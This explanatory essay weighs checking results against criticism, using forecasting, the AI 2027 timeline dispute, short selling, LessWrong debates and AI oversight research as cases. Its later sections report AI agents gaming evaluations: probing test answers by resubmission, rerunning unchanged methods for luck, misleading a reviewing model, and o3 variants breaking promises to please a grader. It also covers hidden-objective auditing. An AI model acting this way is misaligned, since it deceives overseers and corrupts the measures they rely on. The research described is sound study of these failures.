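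AI forecasters have a weaker record on some other kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, within the year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, so that forecast has a Brier score of about 0.90. A good forecaster should expect one such surprise in twenty. But Alexander reports underestimates every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are much stronger evidence of a fault in the forecasts than a single miss.

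### Combining forecasts and criticising them

If a forecaster says 70% and a critic says 50%, one option is to average them. In the earlier example, the average of 60% has an expected score of 0.22. That is better than the 0.23 expected from picking one of the two at random, but worse than the better forecast's 0.21. Averaging can beat both forecasts if they err in opposite directions. If the true chance is 70% and the forecasts are 60% and 85%, the average is 72.5%, which is closer than either.

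A critic can improve a forecast without being as accurate as the person who made it. The AI system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than prediction-market prices on one set of questions, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

Combining forecasts has also helped the bots on Metaculus, up to a point. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

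There is less evidence that criticism helps. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews 11 Metaculus analyses, mentions a prize-winning bot maker who found that the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical. In two small tests, giving copies of a model different personalities led to little or no improvement. Prize-winning bots called models about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. Some of those calls were for critique, but others were for research or combining forecasts, so we can't tell how much the critique contributed.

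Criticism of bots' repeated errors clearly did work. If events that a bot calls 60% likely have happened 75% of the time, its forecasts near 60% are too low, and its maker can raise them. Corrections of this sort, based on the bots' past results, improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That is almost as large as the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025, though the two figures come from different sets of questions. A long record can confirm this kind of criticism because it applies to many forecasts rather than one.

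In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to argue about their forecasts for several months, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the superforecasters and experts equally accurate overall. Finding out whether the arguments helped would require comparing forecasts from before and after them.

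### Errors that show before the outcome

Some forecasts contradict each other, and anyone can confirm that immediately. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. The two must add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong by 10 points or more. Changing both to 50% improves the total Brier score from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not the bill passes.

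In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking for contradictions in the answers of AI systems when people can't otherwise verify them. They found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. In a later study, Paleka, Tramèr and others found that AI forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

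A contradiction between forecasts shows that at least one is wrong but usually not which one to change, much as a failed prediction doesn't show which of a scientist's assumptions is false. Consistent forecasts can also be badly wrong. For example, a 10% chance that a bill passes and a 90% chance that it fails are consistent forecasts even if the true probabilities are the other way round.

If a forecast comes from a model, critics can also check the model's code for mistakes and test how much the forecast changes when the model's assumptions change. One such criticism led to a long dispute.

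### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might become superhuman within a few years. It includes a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. One version of the model extended the trend in these estimates. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique.

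Part of the critique concerned a curve on which the task length starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches an infinite task length after 45 months, even if it starts at a nanosecond. If the reduction were 5%, it would take 90 months. The model included no uncertainty about this percentage, although the result depended heavily on it.

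Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it is harder to settle what follows from it. Titotal thought the curve had little justification. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite task length. It concluded that the timelines model should have given more weight to faster-than-exponential growth.

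| Criticism | How to check it | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| The code misjudges how much AI speeds up AI research | Run the model backwards and compare it with estimates for past years | Accepted |
| Very different curves fit the same data | Fit them and compare | Accepted |
| Faster-than-exponential growth gets too much weight | By argument until more data arrive | Rejected |
| The model is too weak to base decisions on | No agreed test | Rejected, because a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone |

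For the second criticism, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reaches an infinite task length by 2030, and the other reaches a few months. This is useful because it shows that the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

The accepted criticisms made a material difference to the forecast. Fixing the bug in the code moved the model's median date by about nine months. After the authors also dealt with problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few they found themselves, the median with one author's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500.

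These corrections don't show that the original date was wrong. If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the original 55% forecast will get a better Brier score (0.20) than the corrected 30% (0.49), even though the bug was real. If none arrives by then, the corrected forecast will score better, but that won't show that all of titotal's objections were right.

Later evidence has moved the authors' forecasts in both directions. During 2025 they came to expect slower progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's trend had been rising faster than expected. By August 2026 the authors judged that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's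 human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied on a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) returns to roughly the original forecast date but drops much of the original method. It describes forecasting from task lengths as having "huge weaknesses", including disagreement over the shape of the curve, and favours extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. The new date is still a forecast rather than an observed outcome, so it can't show that the original forecast was right.

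### Betting against the price

A critic who thinks a probability is too high can also bet against it. If a prediction market sells a contract for 70 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and the true chance is 50%, someone who bets against it gains 20 cents per contract on average. The bettor only has to be right that 70% is too high and doesn't need to know the true chance. Habryka suggested that stock trading might be another field, like computer security, in which people can check criticism with little effort. But he added that a good trader usually also has to understand what everyone else is right about.

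ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so any forecast that differs from the price is in effect a criticism of it. According to *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, 442 of 527 forecasters (84%) scored worse than they would have by copying the price. Some scored better, but none demonstrably beat the price. With 527 forecasters, a few dozen could look significantly better through luck alone.

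Traders who are right about a price can still lose money if the price takes too long to correct. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back later for less. Suppose a share costs $100 but is worth $50. If the price falls to $50, the short seller makes $50, minus the cost of borrowing. But if the price first rises to $200, the short seller is $100 down and may have to buy the share back because the broker demands more collateral than the seller can provide.

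In early 2016, short sellers published allegations of wrongdoing at Wirecard, a German payments company, but by September 2018 its share price had more than quadrupled. In 2019 the German financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against the company. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. Anyone who bet against it in early 2016 and held the bet until the collapse would have needed enough money to cover paper losses of more than three times what they had sold the shares for.

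Activist short sellers try to shorten the wait by publishing their evidence after betting that a share price will fall. Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian (2016) found that even small investors could bring down an inflated share price this way, because shareholders who believed the evidence sold their shares. The evidence can also lead to an investigation. In January 2020 the short seller Muddy Waters publicised an anonymous report that the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee was inventing sales. In April the company admitted that employees had fabricated transactions.

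A fall in a company's share price doesn't confirm an allegation against it, since a false report can also cause a fall. Joshua Mitts (2020) studied 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking medium-sized and large companies. Share prices tended to fall when the articles appeared and then recover, and there were signs of suspicious options trading around publication. An author who bets on the fall and takes the profit before the price recovers can make money from a wrong criticism.

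The share of allegations that investigators later confirm is a better measure, but it can be far below the share that are true. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. Suppose short sellers accuse 100 companies of fraud, 60 are guilty, and investigators catch a third of the guilty ones. They would then confirm only 20 of the 60 true allegations. In practice they would probably confirm more, because a public accusation makes an investigation more likely.

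Other figures can't supply the hit rate. When the short seller Hindenburg Research closed in January 2025, its founder said that regulators had charged nearly 100 people at least partly because of its work. That figure counts people rather than allegations, and it leaves out allegations that led nowhere. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou (2010) found that short selling increased during the 19 months before the public learned that a company had misrepresented its finances. They began with companies that regulators had already caught, so their result is closer to a measure of recall, the share of real frauds that short sellers notice. It suggests that short sellers notice many real frauds early, but it doesn't show how often they suspect honest companies.

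## When does measuring results make claims easier to check than criticism?

Anyone can add up a trader's profits without hearing why the trader bought or sold. It is often harder to tell whether a criticism was good. In 2025 this difference became central to the LessWrong dispute between Zack M. Davis, who writes for the site, and Oliver Habryka, who runs it.

### Does it matter who makes a criticism?

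Some LessWrong users objected to critics who wrote few posts of their own. Habryka compared one frequent critic to a coach who doesn't play the sport but complains about everything the players do. Davis found this objection puzzling. In Davis's view, a critical comment is valuable if it points out a real error and harmful if the error doesn't exist, no matter who wrote the comment.

Davis had recently written a post that mistakenly used a function's largest absolute value as a measure of size for every continuous function on the number line. A commenter pointed out that some of these functions, such as *f*(*x*) = *x*, grow without limit and so have no finite size by this measure. Davis argued that the correction would have been just as useful from a language model, or from a program that typed random characters and happened to produce the same sentence.

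Davis accepted that nobody should let the random program comment, because nearly everything else it typed would be gibberish. When readers are unsure whether a comment is right, what they know about its author is evidence. But Davis doubted that having written posts is much evidence. Coaches learn a game by playing it, but people hardly need to have written posts to write good comments.

Habryka was more concerned with criticism that may or may not be right. He argued that criticism is easy to produce, often wrong and hard to evaluate, while good work is hard to produce but "relatively easy to verify" in fields where people can measure its overall performance. He therefore considered one good piece of work strong evidence that its author is worth engaging with, and a moderate amount of uncertain criticism weak evidence. He made exceptions for computer security and perhaps trading.

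One commenter asked why people couldn't judge critics by their past criticisms, which seemed much easier to evaluate than a paper. Another suspected that the complaints about missing posts were mostly a rationalisation, and said people would complain just as much if the critic had written two posts that the site's staff singled out as especially good. The critic, unsure at first, then remembered having written two such posts.

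Others worried about asking critics to produce a whole alternative. Titotal didn't need to write a rival scenario to show that very different curves fitted the data behind *AI 2027*, and might not have bothered if one had been required. A defender of such requests answered that detailed scenarios are scarce, and saw no sign that asking for them had reduced criticism much. The defender argued that someone who has finally redecorated a shared room can fairly ask the people who complain to do some painting. Another commenter replied that someone allergic to the new potted plants has a valid complaint even if they don't paint anything.

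Nobody in the exchange gave figures on how well someone's posts or past criticisms predict the quality of their next criticism. Habryka's argument also doesn't apply to some LessWrong posts. Nobody can yet measure the performance of a post predicting what AI will be like in 2035, and an essay on ethics may never have any performance to measure. Readers can vote for such posts, but the votes only show whether readers liked them.

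### Why a result is easier to score than a criticism

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will have to come back within a month. Someone supplies a program that predicts correctly for 830 of the next 1,000 patients, while the hospital's old method predicts correctly for 780. The hospital can see that the program is more accurate without reading its code.

Suppose a critic says that the program mishandles patients whose age is missing. The criticism may be true, but its value depends on what would have happened without it. It is worth little if the error affects only four patients or the programmer was about to fix it anyway.

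The hospital could measure the effect of the error by running the program with and without the correction on the same 1,000 patients. Critics of software can often test their objections this way. But an author who drops a chapter after a reviewer objects to it publishes only one version of the book, so nobody learns how it would have done with the chapter included.

Working out how much a flaw in a research paper matters can take more effort than finding it. In *The hard part isn’t noticing when papers are bad*, a researcher looks back on years of criticising papers. The criticisms were generally correct, but after further investigation the researcher often concluded that a paper with serious methodological problems was still right about its main claims.

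A score may also verify only part of what the author claims. The 830 correct predictions show that the program works at that hospital. If its author says that it works by detecting early signs of infection, someone still has to examine that explanation, and the score doesn't make criticism of it any easier to check.

### What a useful measure needs

Checking claims by their results works well when the measure captures the goal, arrives soon enough to be useful, contains little random noise and can't be raised by cheating. The hospital's measure could fail the last condition if staff knew which patients the program predicted would stay well and turned those patients away when they returned.

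The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list, with five conditions that make a task verifiable, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His purpose was different, because he wanted to know which tasks developers can train AI to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

| Condition for checking a claim by its results | Nearest condition on Wei's list | How they differ |
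|---|---|---|
| The measure captures the goal | Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are | People can agree on a measure that leaves out something they care about |
| It arrives soon | Fast to verify: within seconds | A person can wait a month for one result, but training needs a great many |
| It has little noise | Low noise: the check follows the quality of the solution closely | Wei's version also covers part of capturing the goal |
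| Nobody can raise it by cheating | None | A score can follow quality closely until someone tries to raise it |
| Not needed for a single claim | Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at once | Matters for training |
| Not needed for a single claim | Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Matters for training |

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks can therefore show that AI does well where checking is easy, but they contain few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

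Wei gives some good examples of claims that are harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy for most people would take years. He is less convincing when he writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

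His most practical point is that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. A teacher with an answer key can mark a maths problem at a glance, and a programmer with thorough tests doesn't have to read every new program line by line. Someone has to make sure that the tests are good, but only once. If the tests take 10 hours to write and save half an hour on each program, then after 20 programs they have saved as much time as they took to write.

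### Rebuilding a game that comes with its own answer key

Reconstructions of old games' source code can be tested almost perfectly. Companies usually sell a game as machine code, the bytes that a computer runs, and keep the readable source code to themselves, so hobbyists have spent years trying to reconstruct it. In a "matching" reconstruction, the new code has to produce exactly the same bytes as the original game when run through the same compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this gives AI agents a pass-or-fail check that they can run for hours without a person grading their work.

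One project first tried working without such a check. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild a shooting game, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt version started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

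Much of the code was also wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. The reviewer caught some bugs, but it had no definition of "correct" to apply. When an agent wrote a comment justifying a departure from the original game, the reviewer tended to accept the justification instead of checking the original.

Criticism failed here, and so did checking results. The team had also been judging the work by whether the game started and loaded maps, which anyone could see. But those results didn't show whether the team had met its goal of reproducing the whole game accurately.

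The team then introduced an automatic check against the original. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents tried to cheat the check at first, but after three months the reconstruction contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte. Some of the others may also be correct, because different bytes can do the same thing.

Even an exact match doesn't provide everything people want from source code. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Chris Lewis, who reconstructs Nintendo 64 games and thinks the code should also look like something a developer of that era would plausibly have written. Matching bytes can't show that, so a person still has to read the code. An exact match also reproduces the original's bugs. Heumann's team had hoped to fix bugs and make the game run on more systems, but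 put off modernising it in order to concentrate on reproducing the original.

### AI research scored by one number

Research rarely has an original to compare with, but some research questions still allow a single score. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the problem was how to train a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

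PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the true answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the strong model's best accuracy is 80%, and it reaches 70% with the new method, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. They reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

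The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was often correct, so a model could do well without learning anything from its teacher. In a programming task, they were supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran the code to find out. They also tried many random starting points for training and kept whichever happened to score best.

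In the most ingenious trick, an agent changed its prediction for one test question, submitted everything again and checked whether the score went up. If it did, the new answer was right. The agents used this to get the answers to the five questions they were least sure about. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, though they had put a lot of effort into making the tests hard to cheat. Limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours.

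Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. Even so, the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents chose methods by their scores on the same test. On new tasks, which provide better evidence, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, where it still doubled the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths but made the programming results worse than the weak teacher's. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and found no statistically significant improvement.

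The score was therefore a good check on the narrow claim that a method works with these models and this data. The claim that the method is a good way to train AI models in general needed more tests, and the methods passed only some of them. Wei discusses problems where a method doesn't need to work more generally. Google's AlphaEvolve system looks for solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size. It doesn't matter if a method works only for 11 hexagons, because people only want the arrangement it finds.

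The experiment supports Habryka's view in one respect. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They conclude that the main difficulty is now designing good tests.

### Making the score harder to cheat

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up study, tried to design better measures. It had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller AI models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Each kind had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of their improvements, so they couldn't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. For example, if a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 0% on a third,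 the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour secret and rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Another copy of Claude read the agents' code before it ran to check that they weren't using forbidden data.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on the secret benchmark. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the results didn't carry over to other tests.

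These results are more convincing than the 0.97 because they held up on tests the agents couldn't practise on. But every test was a stand-in for how a model behaves in real use. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive further training, and a method could have harmed an ability they didn't measure.

The agents also beat the human researchers' best ideas on all seven behaviours for which people submitted any. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average.

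Some agents deliberately exploited this noise. A monitoring model detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

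The true number may be higher than 39, because the monitor counted only the cheating it detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since Claude's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

Both experiments still needed critics to read the methods and notice that a high score came from running the code or imitating a benchmark. These criticisms were fairly easy to confirm, because the evidence was in the agents' code and records. They also clearly mattered, because a score obtained by cheating doesn't support the claim.

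### Keeping score on critics

People can also measure how well critics perform, though each way of doing so misses something.

| Measure | What it shows | How a critic could do well without being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | Recall | By objecting to everything |
| Share of reports upheld | Hit rate | By reporting only obvious misprints |
| Winnings from bets | Whether the critic's probabilities beat the accepted ones | By being lucky in a few bets |

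Researchers can plant faults in AI models, just as they planted mistakes in papers to test peer reviewers and AI error-checkers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective to study whether auditors could uncover it. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its auditing methods could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that concealed its intentions would presumably be harder to catch, just as real errors in a paper may be harder to find than planted ones.

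A record of upheld reports has the advantage of covering real errors. Suppose that about 15% of criticisms in some field prove right, which is close to curl's usual rate for security reports, and a new critic then has 12 out of 20 upheld. The critic's record is 60%, but 20 criticisms aren't many, and the critic may have been lucky or picked easy targets. One way to allow for luck is to start every critic with an imaginary record of 3 hits in 20, which is 15%, and add the real one to it. If *k* of a critic's *n* criticisms have been upheld, then:

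expected hit rate = (3 + *k*) / (20 + *n*)

For this critic, that gives (3 + 12)/(20 + 20) = 15/40, or 37.5%. If the critic had 120 of 200 upheld, which is the same rate, the estimate would rise to 123/220, or about 56%.

The best way to choose the length of the imaginary record is to look at how much the hit rates of established critics in the field differ. Starting with 3 hits in 20 means assuming that nearly all critics have hit rates between about 3% and 33%. If critics differ more than that, the record should be shorter. Starting with 0.6 hits in 4, which is still 15%, would give an estimate of 52.5% for the same 12 out of 20.

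Even the lower estimate could change whether a criticism is worth reading. In the earlier code review example, which used invented figures, reading a comment with a 15% chance of being right wastes about 5 minutes on average, while reading one with a 37.5% chance saves about 9. A critic's comments can be worth reading even if the critic has never written a post or a program.

A critic's own good work could still count towards the starting figure. If critics who had also written good posts turned out to be right 30% of the time, readers could start them at 6 in 20 instead of 3 in 20, and the same record of 12 out of 20 would then give 45%. LessWrong could find out whether these critics are right more often by checking a sample of comments. In the tests of AI models, those that solved more problems were usually better at judging answers, but there were clear exceptions.

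A critic's record matters less if readers can check the criticism themselves. Even if the commenter who corrected Davis had been wrong about everything else, *f*(*x*) = *x* would still grow without limit. But for readers who can't follow the mathematics, the commenter's record may be the best evidence they have.

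## Can AI training and oversight rely on criticism being easier?

A critic can build a track record only where someone eventually learns which criticisms were right. That doesn't happen for much of the work people hope to give to AI. The most discussed example is alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody can score most of this research, so if AI does it, people will need another way to judge it.

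### Leike's hope that people only have to confirm flaws

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) sorts tasks into levels to explain how AI critics could help. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, such as deciding whether a reported bug is real. They can judge level-two tasks with help from an AI assistant that does only level-one tasks. For example, a very long program may be too hard for anyone to review properly alone, but an assistant can point out a suspicious line and an input that makes the program fail, and a programmer can try the input. Once people trust assistants at level two, they can use them to judge work at level three, and so on.

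Leike thinks reaching level two would already be very useful. People could then use any alignment research that has no flaw they could confirm after someone pointed it out. They wouldn't need to come up with the idea or find its flaws themselves.

He also argues that if research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, researchers could never convince one another, and everyone would have to work out each idea alone. This is a good argument that people can recognise some good ideas, but researchers also convince one another of wrong ones. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that any map needs at most four colours, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

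Leike raises several problems himself. A model rewarded for winning people's approval may learn to write proposals that look good but contain flaws people can't see. A model may also know which level a task belongs to when people don't, and may behave well only on tasks that people can check. If an assistant needs a complicated test to demonstrate a bug, people may need a second assistant to look for bugs in the test.

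Level two also depends on the assistant finding the flaws. If a proposal has 10 serious flaws and the assistant has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it has only an 11% chance of finding them all. People would still end up with a better proposal, but they couldn't safely conclude that it was sound.

### Can buyers tell what is wrong with what they buy?

Christiano thinks that in almost every field of research and development, judging work is much easier than doing it, and that this is why people can delegate most work. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. A customer who can run a program, read its tests and question the programmer has an easier job than the programmer. Christiano expects the same of philosophy and forecasting, though he accepts that the evidence there is less objective. He argues that even if somebody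 deliberately built a computer chip that only seemed useful, recognising a good explanation of its flaws would be much easier than building the chip.

His earlier exchange with Wentworth was largely about what people can check in principle, whereas Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, discusses what buyers notice in practice. Wentworth thinks that if he picked a random item in his house, such as the keyboard or the fridge, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault he hadn't noticed. The fault would make his life worse, and he would gladly have paid to fix it. Buyers who don't notice a fault don't avoid the product, so the manufacturer has little reason to improve it.

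Wentworth expects the same of alignment research done by AI. He thinks it will have important flaws that people won't notice, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to.

Measuring results doesn't always help. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. If the product fails, a worker may still not know whether his part caused the failure.

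The evidence from household products is weak, because Wentworth gives only one worked-out case, a dispute with Christiano about portable air conditioners. One commenter reported the opposite experience, saying that research into popular products had mostly turned up clever features they hadn't known about. The commenter also pointed out that you can find faults in almost anything if you spend enough time looking, so what matters is how long it takes to find them.

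Both experiences could be typical. A fridge can have a fault worth fixing and still be far better than one its owner could build, which is enough to make delegating the work worthwhile. The severity of the unnoticed faults matters more. An unnecessarily noisy fridge does its owner little harm, but a hidden flaw in a test for dangerous AI could do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved by delegating.

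### Rewarding a critic for its verdict and its help

Developers can train a model to criticise instead of relying on the critical ability it already has. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. They trained only the critic model, which judges an author model's solution to a mathematics problem and suggests changes before the author model revises it.

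At first, the researchers rewarded the critic whenever the author's revised answer was correct. The critic became too cautious and encouraged the author to leave its answers unchanged. The author was already right on about 66% of the problems, so a critic that approved everything would usually earn the reward.

They also tried giving the critic 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right and nothing when the final answer was wrong. This critic became too aggressive and made more correct answers wrong. If objecting always fixed a wrong answer and always ruined a right one, the critic would score more on average by objecting unless the answer had more than an 83% chance of being right.

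Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages:

1. The critic earns a point if its verdict on the original answer is correct.
2. It earns a point if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its own verdict was correct. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the critic that the first stage produced.

The table gives results for an author and a critic that both started as Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. The tests are competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA).

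| Test | Author's accuracy alone | With the better of two critics rewarded only for revisions | With Critique-RL | Critique-RL's verdicts that were correct | Correct if it always gave the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 85.2% | 54.3% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 75.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% | 63.4% |

The critic had clearly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but on AQuA this barely helped the model that wrote the answers. Rewarding correct verdicts in the second stage also made only a modest difference. When Xi and colleagues trained a smaller model without that reward and the penalty, its accuracy on MATH after revision fell from 48.6% to 47.3%.

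### Rewarding a critic for one error that an outside check confirms

In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has a narrower job. A biography or program is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check, so the critic just has to find one it will fail. Training repeats four steps:

1. The author model writes a biography or a program.
2. The critic names one fact that is probably wrong, or one test that the program will probably fail.
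3. An outside check looks up the fact in Wikipedia or runs the test.
4. If the check confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the author 0. Otherwise the author earns 1 and the critic 0.

Training raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. An older method that checks every fact reached 86.7% but needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for this training.

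In programming, RLAC ran 192,000 tests, while the older method ran 7.86 million. RLAC's average score across several benchmarks was 56.6, compared with 55.9 for the older method and 55.1 before training. But RLAC used 2,000 practice problems instead of about 22,000. It ran about 96 tests per problem instead of 357, a much smaller reduction than in the total number of tests.

The critic had to keep learning along with the author. When the researchers trained only the author, it learned to avoid the kinds of error that the fixed critic looked for. By the end, about 19% of the facts this critic challenged were wrong, compared with about 40% for a critic that kept learning. Challenging facts at random might have worked almost as well as using the fixed critic, since 17.5% of the facts in the author's test biographies were wrong.

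The usual score, the percentage of stated facts that are correct, didn't reveal this problem. The author with the unchanging critic scored 82.5%, slightly more than the 81.7% of the author whose critic kept learning. But it did so partly by saying less. It gave about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with almost 20 before training and nearly 22 with the critic that kept learning.

Both methods depend on a reliable check outside the two models, whether an answer key, Wikipedia or a test. When the researchers replaced the outside check's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its level before training. RLAC is good evidence that criticism can reduce the work of checking, but it doesn't show how to train a critic when nobody can check its criticisms.

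### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model may learn to work out what the process that scores its work (the grader) rewards, and to do that. This is more general than learning to avoid one critic's objections, and researchers call it reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what they want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

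| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what the grader seemed to want. During training, the same tendency also grew in choices with no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

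These versions of o3 were trained to improve their abilities, without safety training, so we can't infer from the results how often released models behave like this. The invented documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. For example, both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise less often than usual, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much.

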